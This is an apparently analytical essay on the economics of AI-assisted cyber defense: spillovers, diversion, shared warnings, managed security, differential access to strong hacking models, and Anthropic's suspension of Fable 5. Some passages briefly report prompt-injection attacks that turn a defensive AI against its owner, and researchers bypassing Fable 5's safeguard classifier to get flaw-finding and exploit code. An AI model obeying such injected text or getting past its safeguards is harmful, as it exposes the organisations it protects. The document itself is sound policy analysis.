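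Moving findings through the pool quickly helps, but the pool can still be very large. Athena had taken in about 20,000 findings at its launch and more than 40,000 three weeks later, an increase of roughly 950 a day. At that rate, if each finding were held for 30 days, the pool would contain more than 28,000 at any time. The number would be lower if many findings were duplicates or if intake slowed after the first few weeks. Chainguard also limits what each company can see. Members get only anonymized summaries of other members' findings, and a person reviews each security partner's request before Chainguard sends that partner details of the flaws it can block.

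Chainguard has said that if its pool is growing, it is failing. It expected to begin disclosures in July but didn't begin until September 28, and findings kept coming in during the delay. It had built private fixes for some of them, which protected its members, but anyone who stole the findings could still have used those flaws against everyone else.

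## When one party protects itself, are others safer?

In the model with 10,000 parties, an excludable defense helped only its owner. But a bank that installs AI monitoring on its own network can change the risk to other banks, even if it shares nothing with them. Attackers may turn to the other banks because they are now easier to rob than the monitored one. Or the other banks may become safer because one fewer infected network is sending them malware (software that attackers plant to spy, steal or do damage).

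Spillovers like these can reverse the model's answers. Without spillovers, nobody should have a tool that is worth 5 to its owner and carries a misuse risk of 10. But if each owner's tool also spares other people 8 in damage, society gains 3 per owner, and everyone should have it. With the same misuse risk and no spillovers, everyone should have a tool worth 20. But if that tool works by moving 12 in damage onto other people, society loses 2 per owner and would be better off without it.

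### Attackers who go elsewhere

A burglar who sees iron bars on one house may try the next one. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, calls this the diversion effect. Bars also slow a burglar who comes in anyway, so he takes less, which Shavell calls the theft reduction effect. If every house has bars, burglary pays less, so there is less of it, which is the deterrence effect.

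Let p be the chance that a thief enters a house, and s(x) the value of what he takes if the owner has spent x on precautions. The owner wants to minimize p·s(x) + x. If the precaution is hidden, like a safe, thieves can't react to it, so p stays the same. The owner then stops spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Visible bars also lower p by diverting thieves to neighbors, so the owner spends more on them. If all the owners in a town decided together to install the same bars, they couldn't divert thieves to each other, but p would still fall because theft would be less rewarding.

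Owners acting alone therefore spend less on safes than they would if they decided together, because none of them counts the benefit of deterrence to the others. They may spend too little or too much on bars, depending on whether deterrence or diversion is larger.

Suppose an attacker breaks into ten of 100 similar companies each year, always picks the easiest targets, and costs each victim 100. If none has protection, each company expects to lose 10 a year. AI monitoring costs 4 a year, and attackers can tell from outside which companies have it and prefer those that don't. The first buyer pays 4 and avoids an expected loss of 10, but the other 99 companies still suffer ten break-ins. Once 90 companies have the monitoring, the remaining ten are each certain to lose 100, so they buy it too.

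Now all 100 companies are equally hard to attack. If there are still ten break-ins a year, each company loses 10 as before and also pays 4 for monitoring, but any company that stopped on its own would be worse off. The monitoring is worth its total cost only if universal use prevents more than four of the ten break-ins.

Shavell's standard for society counts only what owners spend on precautions and the effort thieves put into stealing, because somebody still has the stolen goods. By that standard, even what owners would jointly agree to spend is too much. The standard suits computer attacks poorly. A hospital that can't open its records may lose far more than the attacker gains, so the amount victims would jointly choose to spend is a better guide for those attacks.

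*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies diversion in a network where infections can also spread between parties. Each party invests in a chance of being immune. If attacks land at random, parties tend to invest too little, because each ignores the neighbors it might infect. If the attacker sees everyone's defenses before choosing a target, each party has another reason to invest, which is to make the attacker prefer someone else. In an example with two linked parties, each chooses a 66% chance of immunity, though 63% would be best for the two together. The gap is small partly because extra immunity also keeps infections from reaching the neighbor.

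In this model, whether the parties overspend depends on how easily the attacker can target one of them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that concentrating attacks on one target is hard, since it takes precise knowledge of everyone's defenses. When it is very hard, the attacker spreads its attacks almost evenly, and the parties go back to spending too little.

AI could strengthen or weaken diversion. An attacker whose AI surveys thousands of companies overnight can easily find the weakest ones, which makes diversion stronger. But if AI lets the attacker use so few resources per attack that it can hit all 100 companies, it doesn't need to choose among them, and one company's monitoring no longer diverts attacks to the others. Diversion probably remains strong where each attack still takes scarce human work, such as negotiating a ransom.

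Diverting an attack can still help society. If an attack would do 500 in damage at a hospital and 20 at a furniture store, a visible defense at the hospital reduces the total harm even if the attacker hits the store instead. So a developer that can give access to only a few organizations has reason to favor those where an attack would do the most harm. An organization's willingness to pay is a poor guide to this, because some of the protection it pays for may come from diverting attacks to others.

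### Protection that attackers can't see

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 95% of stolen cars with LoJack were recovered, against roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without it.

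Thieves can't tell which cars have a LoJack transmitter, so they are as likely to steal a car with one as any other. Any reduction in a city's thefts from LoJack is therefore entirely a spillover from the owner's point of view. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured this spillover in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998).

LoJack needs local police to cooperate, so it arrived in different places at different times, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. This let Ayres and Levitt compare cities before and after it arrived. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, describes data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, including each city's economy, police and age distribution.

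In central cities, every three LoJack transmitters prevented about one car theft a year. After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though crime was changing quickly in those years, so LoJack may not account for all of the decline. Rates of other crimes didn't change noticeably, which makes it less likely that crime was falling in general or that car thieves had switched to burglary.

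The effect is surprisingly large given that only about 2% of an area's cars had LoJack five years after it arrived. This is probably partly because many stolen cars go to "chop shops", which take them apart to sell the pieces. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a transmitter (1 − 0.97^50). For a shop that handles 100, the chance is 95%. A single transmitter can lead the police to the whole shop, and in Los Angeles alone LoJack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops.

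Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, each additional transmitter benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost. But the owner and the owner's insurer together received less than a tenth of the benefit, so people bought far too few of them.

The same device had the opposite spillover in Mexico, according to *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013). Ford installed LoJack in certain new models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Those cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts in states without the program rose by about 22 a year, mainly among the same models, probably because buyers of stolen parts need them for a particular car.

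About a fifth of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, and the rest seem not to have happened. The one-fifth estimate is uncertain because an earlier draft of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), reported that most of the prevented thefts reappeared in neighboring states.

A vendor could sell AI monitoring as either a visible or a hidden defense. If its customers put a badge on their login pages, attackers can skip them. Customers therefore have a reason to want the badge, whether or not it benefits society. Shavell notes the same of car owners who advertise their alarm with a window sticker. If the vendor keeps its customer list secret, an attacker who breaks into 50 clinics a year will probably run into the software at least once, even if only 3% of clinics have it.

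The software deters attackers only if running into it sets them back by more than one failed break-in. If it just disconnects an intruder, he can attack the next clinic an hour later. To protect clinics that don't have it, the software would need to record the attacker's tools and addresses and pass them to someone who can block them elsewhere or make an arrest. Then a few clinics that have the software without attackers knowing could protect many others. But those few would receive little of the benefit, so someone else might have to pay for the software.

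### Infections that spread

A company whose network is infected often suffers only part of the damage. Attackers may use its machines to send malware to its customers, or use its passwords to log in to a supplier. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airlines to model this kind of problem. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. Similarly, an intruder who reaches one machine on a computer network can more easily reach the rest.

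Their numerical example also applies to two companies with linked networks. An attack can damage a company only once, and the damage costs it 1,000. An unprotected company has a 10% chance of being damaged by a direct attack. If the other company is unprotected, there is also a 20% chance that malware will arrive through the link. Protection costs 95 and stops all direct attacks, but it doesn't stop anything that comes through the link.

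| Expected cost to company A | B protects itself | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | 95 | 295 |
| **A doesn't** | 100 | 280 |

The 280 consists of 100 from direct attacks, plus 180 from a 20% chance of losing 1,000 in the 90% of cases where no direct attack has succeeded. If B protects itself, A saves 5 by doing the same. If B doesn't, A saves 15 by staying unprotected, because the damage may still arrive through B. The companies can therefore end up both paying 95 or both losing 280, and in either case neither gains by changing its decision alone.

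A small subsidy can get the companies out of the bad outcome. If a government pays 16 toward A's protection, A's own cost drops to 79, and protection is worth at least 80 to A whatever B does. Once A is protected, B wants protection too. The companies' combined expected cost, including the government's 16, falls from 560 to 190. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, where enough parties invest that all the others follow.

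If protection costs 150, tipping doesn't work. The companies would still be better off if both paid 150 than if both lost 280. But once B has protected itself, A loses only 100 by going without, so it free rides. Getting both to pay would take a lasting subsidy, a legal requirement or an enforceable agreement. Kunreuther and Heal argue that insurance and liability may not be enough, and suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association.

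The problem can get worse as more parties join the network. An infected machine may attack all its neighbors, whereas a bag goes to only one airline. If ten unprotected neighbors each have a 20% chance of infecting A, there is about an 11% chance that none of them does. Protection that would be worth 100 to A if it were alone is then worth only about 11. In the published version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) note that the incentive to invest sometimes approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

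But this result assumes that protection does nothing about threats from inside the network. The hospital's AI monitoring software also watches traffic from partners. Suppose protection also stopped 90% of the malware coming through the link. If B were unprotected, A would then expect to lose 115 with protection (95 plus 20) and 280 without it, so A would buy protection whatever B did. AI that can spot an intruder already inside the network could therefore solve much of the coordination problem, though A would still ignore the damage its own infections do to B.

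In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, society benefits most from protecting "gatekeepers", the parties an infection has to pass through to reach other parts of the network. But a gatekeeper's own incentive to protect itself depends on how well other parties shield it, so it may spend too little on security. A small firm that remotely manages the computers of 300 dental practices is a gatekeeper, because an intruder there may be able to reach all of them. The case for giving such a firm defensive AI, or paying for part of it, may be stronger than the case for helping a much larger company with few connections.

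### Cleaning other people's computers

Removing malware from a computer protects everyone that computer would have attacked, and there is no practical way to exclude them. Cleanup is therefore a public good, although it happens on private property. But the owner, who may not have noticed the infection, has to find the time or pay a technician.

Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), began infecting Windows computers in late 2008 and became one of the largest ever. Defenders took over the internet addresses it contacted for instructions, so its creators lost control of it and the infected machines connected to the defenders' servers instead. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used records of these connections in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) to track the cleanup over six years.

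Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the centers had no visible effect. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced Windows XP computers. Differences between countries had more to do with how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used.

Free tools could remove Conficker, so a lack of technology wasn't the main obstacle to cleaning up infected machines. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm nobody controlled wasn't worth calling customers about. But the infected machines remained easy targets, and some also had GameOver Zeus, malware that criminals used to steal banking passwords.

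Governments sometimes remove malware without waiting for the owners. In early 2021, attackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs companies' email servers, to install "web shells". These let the attackers send the servers commands over the internet. Many owners removed the shells, but others didn't. In April, the US Justice Department announced that a court had authorized the FBI to delete shells from hundreds of servers in the United States. The FBI sent the delete command through the shells. It didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, so a server whose owner did nothing remained open to the same attack.

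In January 2025 the department announced a larger cleanup, this time of a spying program called PlugX. It said that hackers working for the Chinese government had used the version being removed. The French security company Sekoia had paid $7 for control of an abandoned internet address that many infected computers still contacted. PlugX has a built-in command that makes it delete itself. French police led an international operation to send that command, and the FBI used it on about 4,258 American computers under nine warrants.

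Neither operation needed a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Getting permission to send the commands was harder than sending them. In the United States, it is generally a crime to send a delete command to a stranger's computer without a warrant or the owner's consent, even with good intentions. An American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a computer in Brazil. And if the command crashes a machine that controls a factory, someone has to take responsibility for the damage.

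AI could still improve cleanup. It could recognize infected machines from their traffic, test a removal command on many kinds of systems, and help owners who don't understand a warning from their internet provider. It might also deal with malware that has no convenient delete command. Conficker accepts new instructions only with its creators' digital signature, so the defenders who received its reports couldn't tell it to remove itself. A vulnerability-finding model might discover a flaw in the worm that lets defenders bypass the signature check. But using the flaw would mean breaking into a million private computers in many countries, and the defenders would need legal authority in each country.

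AI may also leave less time for getting that authority. The FBI's Exchange operation became public about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. Six weeks would be far too long if a worm used AI to find new ways into networks and spread within hours. Courts could agree in advance on what evidence they need, what a removal command may affect, and how soon the government must tell owners.

Giving cleanup tools to many more people would add little protection, since most of them couldn't lawfully use the tools on other people's machines. It would also considerably increase the risk of misuse, because a system that can delete malware from strangers' computers may be able to delete other files too. One agency with clear legal authority could do the cleanup for a whole country. Companies that clean their own networks differ because they already have permission.

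### Pooling warnings

Suppose an attacker tries one stolen password at each of 500 companies. Each company sees a single failed login, which looks like an employee's typing mistake. Only someone who can see many companies' records will notice that all the attempts came from the same address. Similarly, inside one company, a strange email, a login from a new device and a large download may each seem harmless to the person who checks it.

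Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the value of connecting such clues within one organization. The organization has several attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker might get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono calculates how much the attacker's first unit of AI raises the chance of a break-in, and divides it by how much the defender's first unit lowers that chance. The ratio is

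R₀ = α·N^ρ / (δ₀·s·(1 + γ(N − 1)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much the attacker's first unit of AI strengthens its attacks |
| N | The number of attack surfaces |
| ρ | How thinly the defender's capacity to process signals spreads over more surfaces, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a fixed amount divided among them) |
| δ₀ | How effective the defender's AI is before attackers adapt to it |
| s | The breadth of the signals that the defender can use |
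| γ | How much a signal from one surface helps on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as on its own surface) |

A unit of AI helps the attacker more than the defender if R₀ is above 1, and the defender more if R₀ is below 1.

If an organization has ten surfaces and a fixed number of analysts, ρ is 1. The ratio is then 10α/(δ₀·s) without shared signals (γ = 0) and α/(δ₀·s) with full sharing (γ = 1), the same as for a single surface. If α is 1 and δ₀·s is 2, full sharing lowers the ratio from 5 to 0.5. Partial sharing may be enough to put the defender ahead, since the ratio drops below 1 once γ exceeds about 0.44.

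The ratio measures amounts of AI rather than money. If a unit costs the attacker much less than it costs the defender, the attacker may do well even with a ratio below 1. The ratio also applies only to the start of the contest. As the defender adds AI, attackers have more reason to learn how to evade it, and Bono calls the resulting loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Suppose the defender in the example has deployed one unit of AI, and the attacker's AI starts to erode the defense's effectiveness at a rate of 50% per unit. Bono's general formula then gives a ratio of 2, even with full sharing. Most of the increase comes from diminishing returns, since a second unit of defense adds less than the first.

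Sharing matters most where defenders are limited by human attention, so AI might reduce the need for it by taking over the analysts' work. If AI could watch ten surfaces as closely as one, ρ would be 0. In the example, the ratio would then be 0.5 without sharing, so the defender would already be ahead. Sharing would still lower the ratio to 0.05.

It may also change how attackers behave. An attack that moves through email, laptops and cloud accounts can do more damage than an attack on one of them, but it leaves more clues for a defender who can connect those clues. Under Bono's assumptions, once γ exceeds a certain level, the attacker does better with a simpler attack on one surface. A government that badly wants to get into a particular target would probably switch to simpler methods rather than give up.

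Bono models a single defender protecting its own systems. From this model he derives the ratio and the result that full sharing cancels the disadvantage of having more surfaces. He treats γ as given, so the model leaves out the cost of connecting the signals. The deterrence result is also formal, but it depends on assumptions about how the attacker's profits change as γ rises.

Bono's claims about many defenders have weaker support because he did not derive them by solving a game with many defenders. He argues that companies spend too much on private defense, because it diverts attackers to others, and too little on shared warnings, because each contributor gets only a small part of the benefit. The first claim extends the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, and Bono describes the second as an analogy with his single-defender results.

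The formula therefore doesn't show that ten companies would improve their odds tenfold by pooling their records. Companies use different software, so a clue from one may be useless to another, and they may hide break-ins from competitors. The claim that companies spend too much on private defense is also doubtful where infections spread, because contagion pushes them toward spending too little. Pooled warnings have limits there too. Bono notes that when attackers plant malware in a trusted supplier's update, as they did with the network software company SolarWinds, connecting signals can help catch what they do next but can't stop the update from spreading.

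The claim that companies share too little information about attacks is more plausible. A company that reports a break-in risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others. Pooling this information requires many contributors but only a few parties to analyze it. For example, ten thousand organizations could send records to one center, whose AI would look for patterns and send back warnings. Monitoring AI is of little use to attackers, so the main danger is that someone could steal the records and learn whose defenses are weak.

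The center can also decide who gets the warnings. If it sends them only to paying members, the members become harder to attack and some attackers may move to nonmembers. If it publishes everything, attackers will read the warnings too. A compromise, also used for early notice of patches, is to warn only those who can use the information to protect others, such as internet providers, email services and makers of security software.

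To get enough records, the center could send warnings only to organizations that contribute them. That rule would work for a bank with a security team, but a small clinic may keep no useful records. The center would have to exempt the clinic or give it software that collects records.

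## Must a defender hold the AI to be protected by it?

In the invented example with 10,000 parties, everyone should hold an excludable defense if it is worth more to its owner than the misuse risk it creates. This assumes that the protected party also directs the AI, but a hospital that leaves its monitoring to a contractor is protected without directing any AI. A defense that protects only paying customers may therefore need far fewer holders than it has customers.

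### Defense as a service

Suppose again that a tool is worth 5 to each party and that each holder creates a misuse risk of 10. If all 10,000 parties hold it, society has a net loss of 50,000. Now suppose only 20 security firms hold it, and each uses it to defend 500 customers. The firms know each network less well than its owner does, so the service is worth only 4 to each customer. The customers gain 40,000 and the firms create a risk of 200, so society has a net gain of 39,800.

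But a thief who steals a provider's access to 500 networks can do much more harm than one who breaks into a single company. If each provider creates a risk of 500 instead of 10, society's gain falls to 30,000. The service stops being worthwhile only when the risk reaches 2,000 per provider. So a few providers can do better than universal ownership even if a break-in at any of them would be quite dangerous.

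In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) suggest giving strong AI first to companies that already protect many others, such as managed security providers, cloud companies and the networks that deliver websites' content. Some can protect people who take no action themselves, and the network companies in the Athena coalition do this.

Customers who share a provider are all exposed to its mistakes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. AI adds new ways for one failure to affect many customers. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes attacks that use carefully worded text to make a defensive AI reveal private information or turn its defenses against its owner. A trick that works on one customer's system may work on all 500 if the provider runs the same AI for everyone.

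### What an outsider can't do

Suppose the hospital's contractor finds a flaw in the server that carries test results from the laboratory to the wards. Installing the patch takes the server down for 20 minutes. The contractor doesn't know that the emergency department has no other way to get blood results at night, or that an old machine in the laboratory stops working whenever the server's software changes. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether to patch tonight, wait until Sunday morning, or leave the server unpatched and block outside connections.

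Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that patching every flaw would disrupt hospitals and utilities, which run continuously, and is often unnecessary. They want AI that helps operators choose which flaws to fix and decide what to do when they can't install a patch. Ee and Kraprayoon add that an organization needs its own "trust layer", the knowledge and tools to supervise a new system. They note that this takes time to build.

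| Task | What it requires | Does the protected organization need a vulnerability-finding model? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking known attacks | Control over incoming traffic | No, a network company can do it |
| Watching for intruders | Records of activity on the network | No, a provider can do it with monitoring AI |
| Changing settings | Knowledge of what depends on them | No, but local staff have to check the changes |
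| Stopping a system for repair | Authority, and knowledge of the consequences | No |
| Searching in-house code | Access to the code | Yes, unless it lets an outside firm search |

In-house code remains the best reason for more defenders to hold the AI, since a company may not want to show that code to an outside firm. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, for example, want US agencies to have access to strong models for the software the agencies own and use themselves, because Glasswing doesn't cover it and only the government is in a position to find and fix its flaws.

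For the other tasks, the hospital mostly needs people who know its systems. It may also have to move more cautiously than its attackers. An attacker whose AI crashes a server can try another one, while a hospital whose defensive AI crashes the same server may have to cancel operations. In September, David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The need for caution is probably part of the reason.

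### Organizations that are slow to defend themselves

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organizations that lag behind in security "trailing-edge organizations". These run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a 2025 UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (proof of identity in addition to a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% figure may overstate the problem, because a small firm whose computers update automatically may not need a written policy.

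Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often made sense because attackers had better uses for their time. Each attack needed skilled people to choose the target, break in and find their way around the network, and there were far more vulnerable companies than trained criminals. The police also caught some of these criminals through human habits, such as reusing malware.

Suppose it costs a criminal $3,000 in skilled labor to attack a small company, the attack works one time in ten, and a success brings in $10,000. The expected return is $1,000, less than the attack costs, so the criminal leaves the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the expected profit is $900, and the company becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed.

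AI will also help attackers find flaws and build attacks sooner, so a company that catches up with today's best defenders could still be too slow.

Much of the debate over whether AI favors attack or defense assumes that defenders will respond to AI. Murphy and Stone build on a 2019 finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Extra spending helps the defender once spending is high, because the defender can eventually find nearly all the flaws in a system that doesn't change. But a company that keeps spending little never reaches that stage. Many companies raise their security budgets only after an attack, and they have less reason to act early because much of the damage falls on their customers.

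Evidence from late 2026 partly supports this forecast. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By November 24, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

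So attacks have become cheaper, as Murphy and Stone expected, but the attackers didn't use newly discovered flaws against these victims. The victims would have gained more from installing old patches and securing passwords than from a model that finds new vulnerabilities. Murphy and Stone likewise want these organizations to repair flaws faster and use more resilient software, and they want governments to encourage the organizations to modernize.

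### Promoting, managing and denying access

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in May 2025 that developers choose who gets an AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They called this "differential access" and described three approaches to it.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities | As many useful defenders as possible, sometimes with money or other help | Startups get early access to build monitoring tools for power and water companies |
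| Manage Access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, whose use the developer monitors | A small group of major software makers searches for flaws |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk abilities | Very few holders | A government keeps the model and uses it to test other organizations' defenses |

When deciding whether to give a defender a model, a developer should consider the model itself, how much harm would follow if attackers got into the defender's organization, and whether the defender can use the model securely. A large cloud company is a strong candidate because a breach there would do great harm and the company can keep the model secure. A water utility may be just as important to protect but unable to secure a dangerous model, so choosing defenders by importance alone would give the model to some of the least secure organizations.

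The last example in the table avoids this problem. The utility gets the results of a very strong AI attacking its network, and the government keeps the AI. Deny by Default therefore restricts who holds the model without necessarily restricting who benefits from it. But it lets the government decide whose network gets tested first.

A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon, who had both worked at the institute, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were managing access without doing enough to promote it. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. China kept Covid out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when it reopened. A period of restricted access can also end badly if hospitals and utilities don't use it to strengthen their defenses.

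One proposal is a government-backed program that would choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send people to install them. One US program is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital network, where a tool can fail without harming patients. Engineers could then work inside the hospitals, which may not be able to compete with banks for security staff.

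Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that cost is an obstacle, estimating that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. At that ratio, if monitoring a clinic's network costs $200 a month with a small model, it would cost $5,000 with Mythos, and the clinic probably wouldn't buy it. Many defensive tasks may need only the cheaper model, which is also less dangerous to distribute.

The criticism fits the evidence from Glasswing, where partners with large security teams used their access to disclose many more flaws. It is less certain that the proposed program would work. CSIS notes that the strongest results for AI-enabled defense still come from controlled tests and pilot projects, and a tool that does well in a simulated hospital may fail in a real one with 20-year-old equipment.

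### How access has widened

Developers have widened access by adding members to a restricted program, by vetting a larger group of users, and by releasing a model to everyone with its dangerous abilities blocked.

Glasswing took the first route. It grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 in June, when Anthropic added groups from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, so the program favors organizations whose defenses protect others. But Anthropic also expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, at least a thousand times as many as Glasswing had.

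OpenAI relied more on vetting. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program is open to security companies, other organizations and independent researchers who pass its checks. By June it offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, with more access for those in higher tiers. OpenAI has also proposed extending the program to allied democracies. This approach could help the independent researchers whom Glasswing left out, but it also means more holders to check. Willing (2026) reports in *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems* that Athena's members also draw on findings from OpenAI's Daybreak program, so people can benefit from OpenAI's models without using them.

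On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone. When a Fable 5 user asks for something that looks like hacking, a smaller AI system called a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
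|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | Organizations that Anthropic selects and that meet its security requirements | A Mythos model for defensive work |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Companies and individuals that pass OpenAI's vetting | Models tuned for security, with access that depends on the user's tier |
| General release of Fable 5 | Anyone Anthropic serves | The full model for most work, and an older model for blocked security requests |

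A classifier can't distinguish a maintainer looking for a flaw from an attacker looking for the same one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This has little effect on most users, but it removes some of the model's value as an excludable defense, because a company that wants to search its own code for flaws needs the abilities the classifier blocks.

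Such a company can still use weaker tools. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches using its public models. Later in the year, it made the security abilities of Mythos 5 available to more defenders. In practice, most organizations therefore choose between a strong tool and a somewhat weaker one, and how much they lose by using the weaker one depends on what tools attackers have.

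### How long does a head start last?

By restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave its partners a head start on attackers, but it lost its lead over OpenAI within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too.

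The head start ends when a comparable open-weight model is released, since anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. A second company's restricted model doesn't end it, because criminals may not be able to use that one either. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

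If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open model would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

Defenders need much of that time. Before Glasswing, the partners typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw, and owners often take three months to install a patch even when attackers are already using the flaw. Together that is about six and a half months. A seven-month head start would be barely long enough for a flaw that the holder found on the first day, and a four-month head start would end before most owners had installed the fix.

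The most capable models have also kept improving. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

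AISI's test shows that a defender who has prepared for the best model of April isn't ready for the best model of December. It doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-guarded company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the AI some extra help. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

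Each new model gives whoever has it first another head start. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the newest can handle tasks only 36 to 55% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

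The holders of restricted models may therefore keep a lead over most criminals for years, even though attackers catch up with any particular model in months. That lead could be enough to protect shared code, because the holders can keep finding flaws before attackers do and publishing the fixes. But a company that needs a strong model to search its own code doesn't benefit unless it gains access to a restricted model or hires someone who has access. Until then, it may have no better model than the criminals do.

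### What a supplier can take back

On the evening of Friday, June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The US government had ordered it to deny access to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

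The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent legal process. When Anthropic later ran its own tests, every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

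The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, in the United States and abroad.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often than before. It had also promised the government early access to major new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

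If a London hospital's contractor had just moved its monitoring to Mythos 5, the contractor would have had to switch to another model overnight or leave the network unwatched. But any patch it had already published with the model's help would have kept working, in London and everywhere else, because a government can't recall a fix that millions of people have copied.

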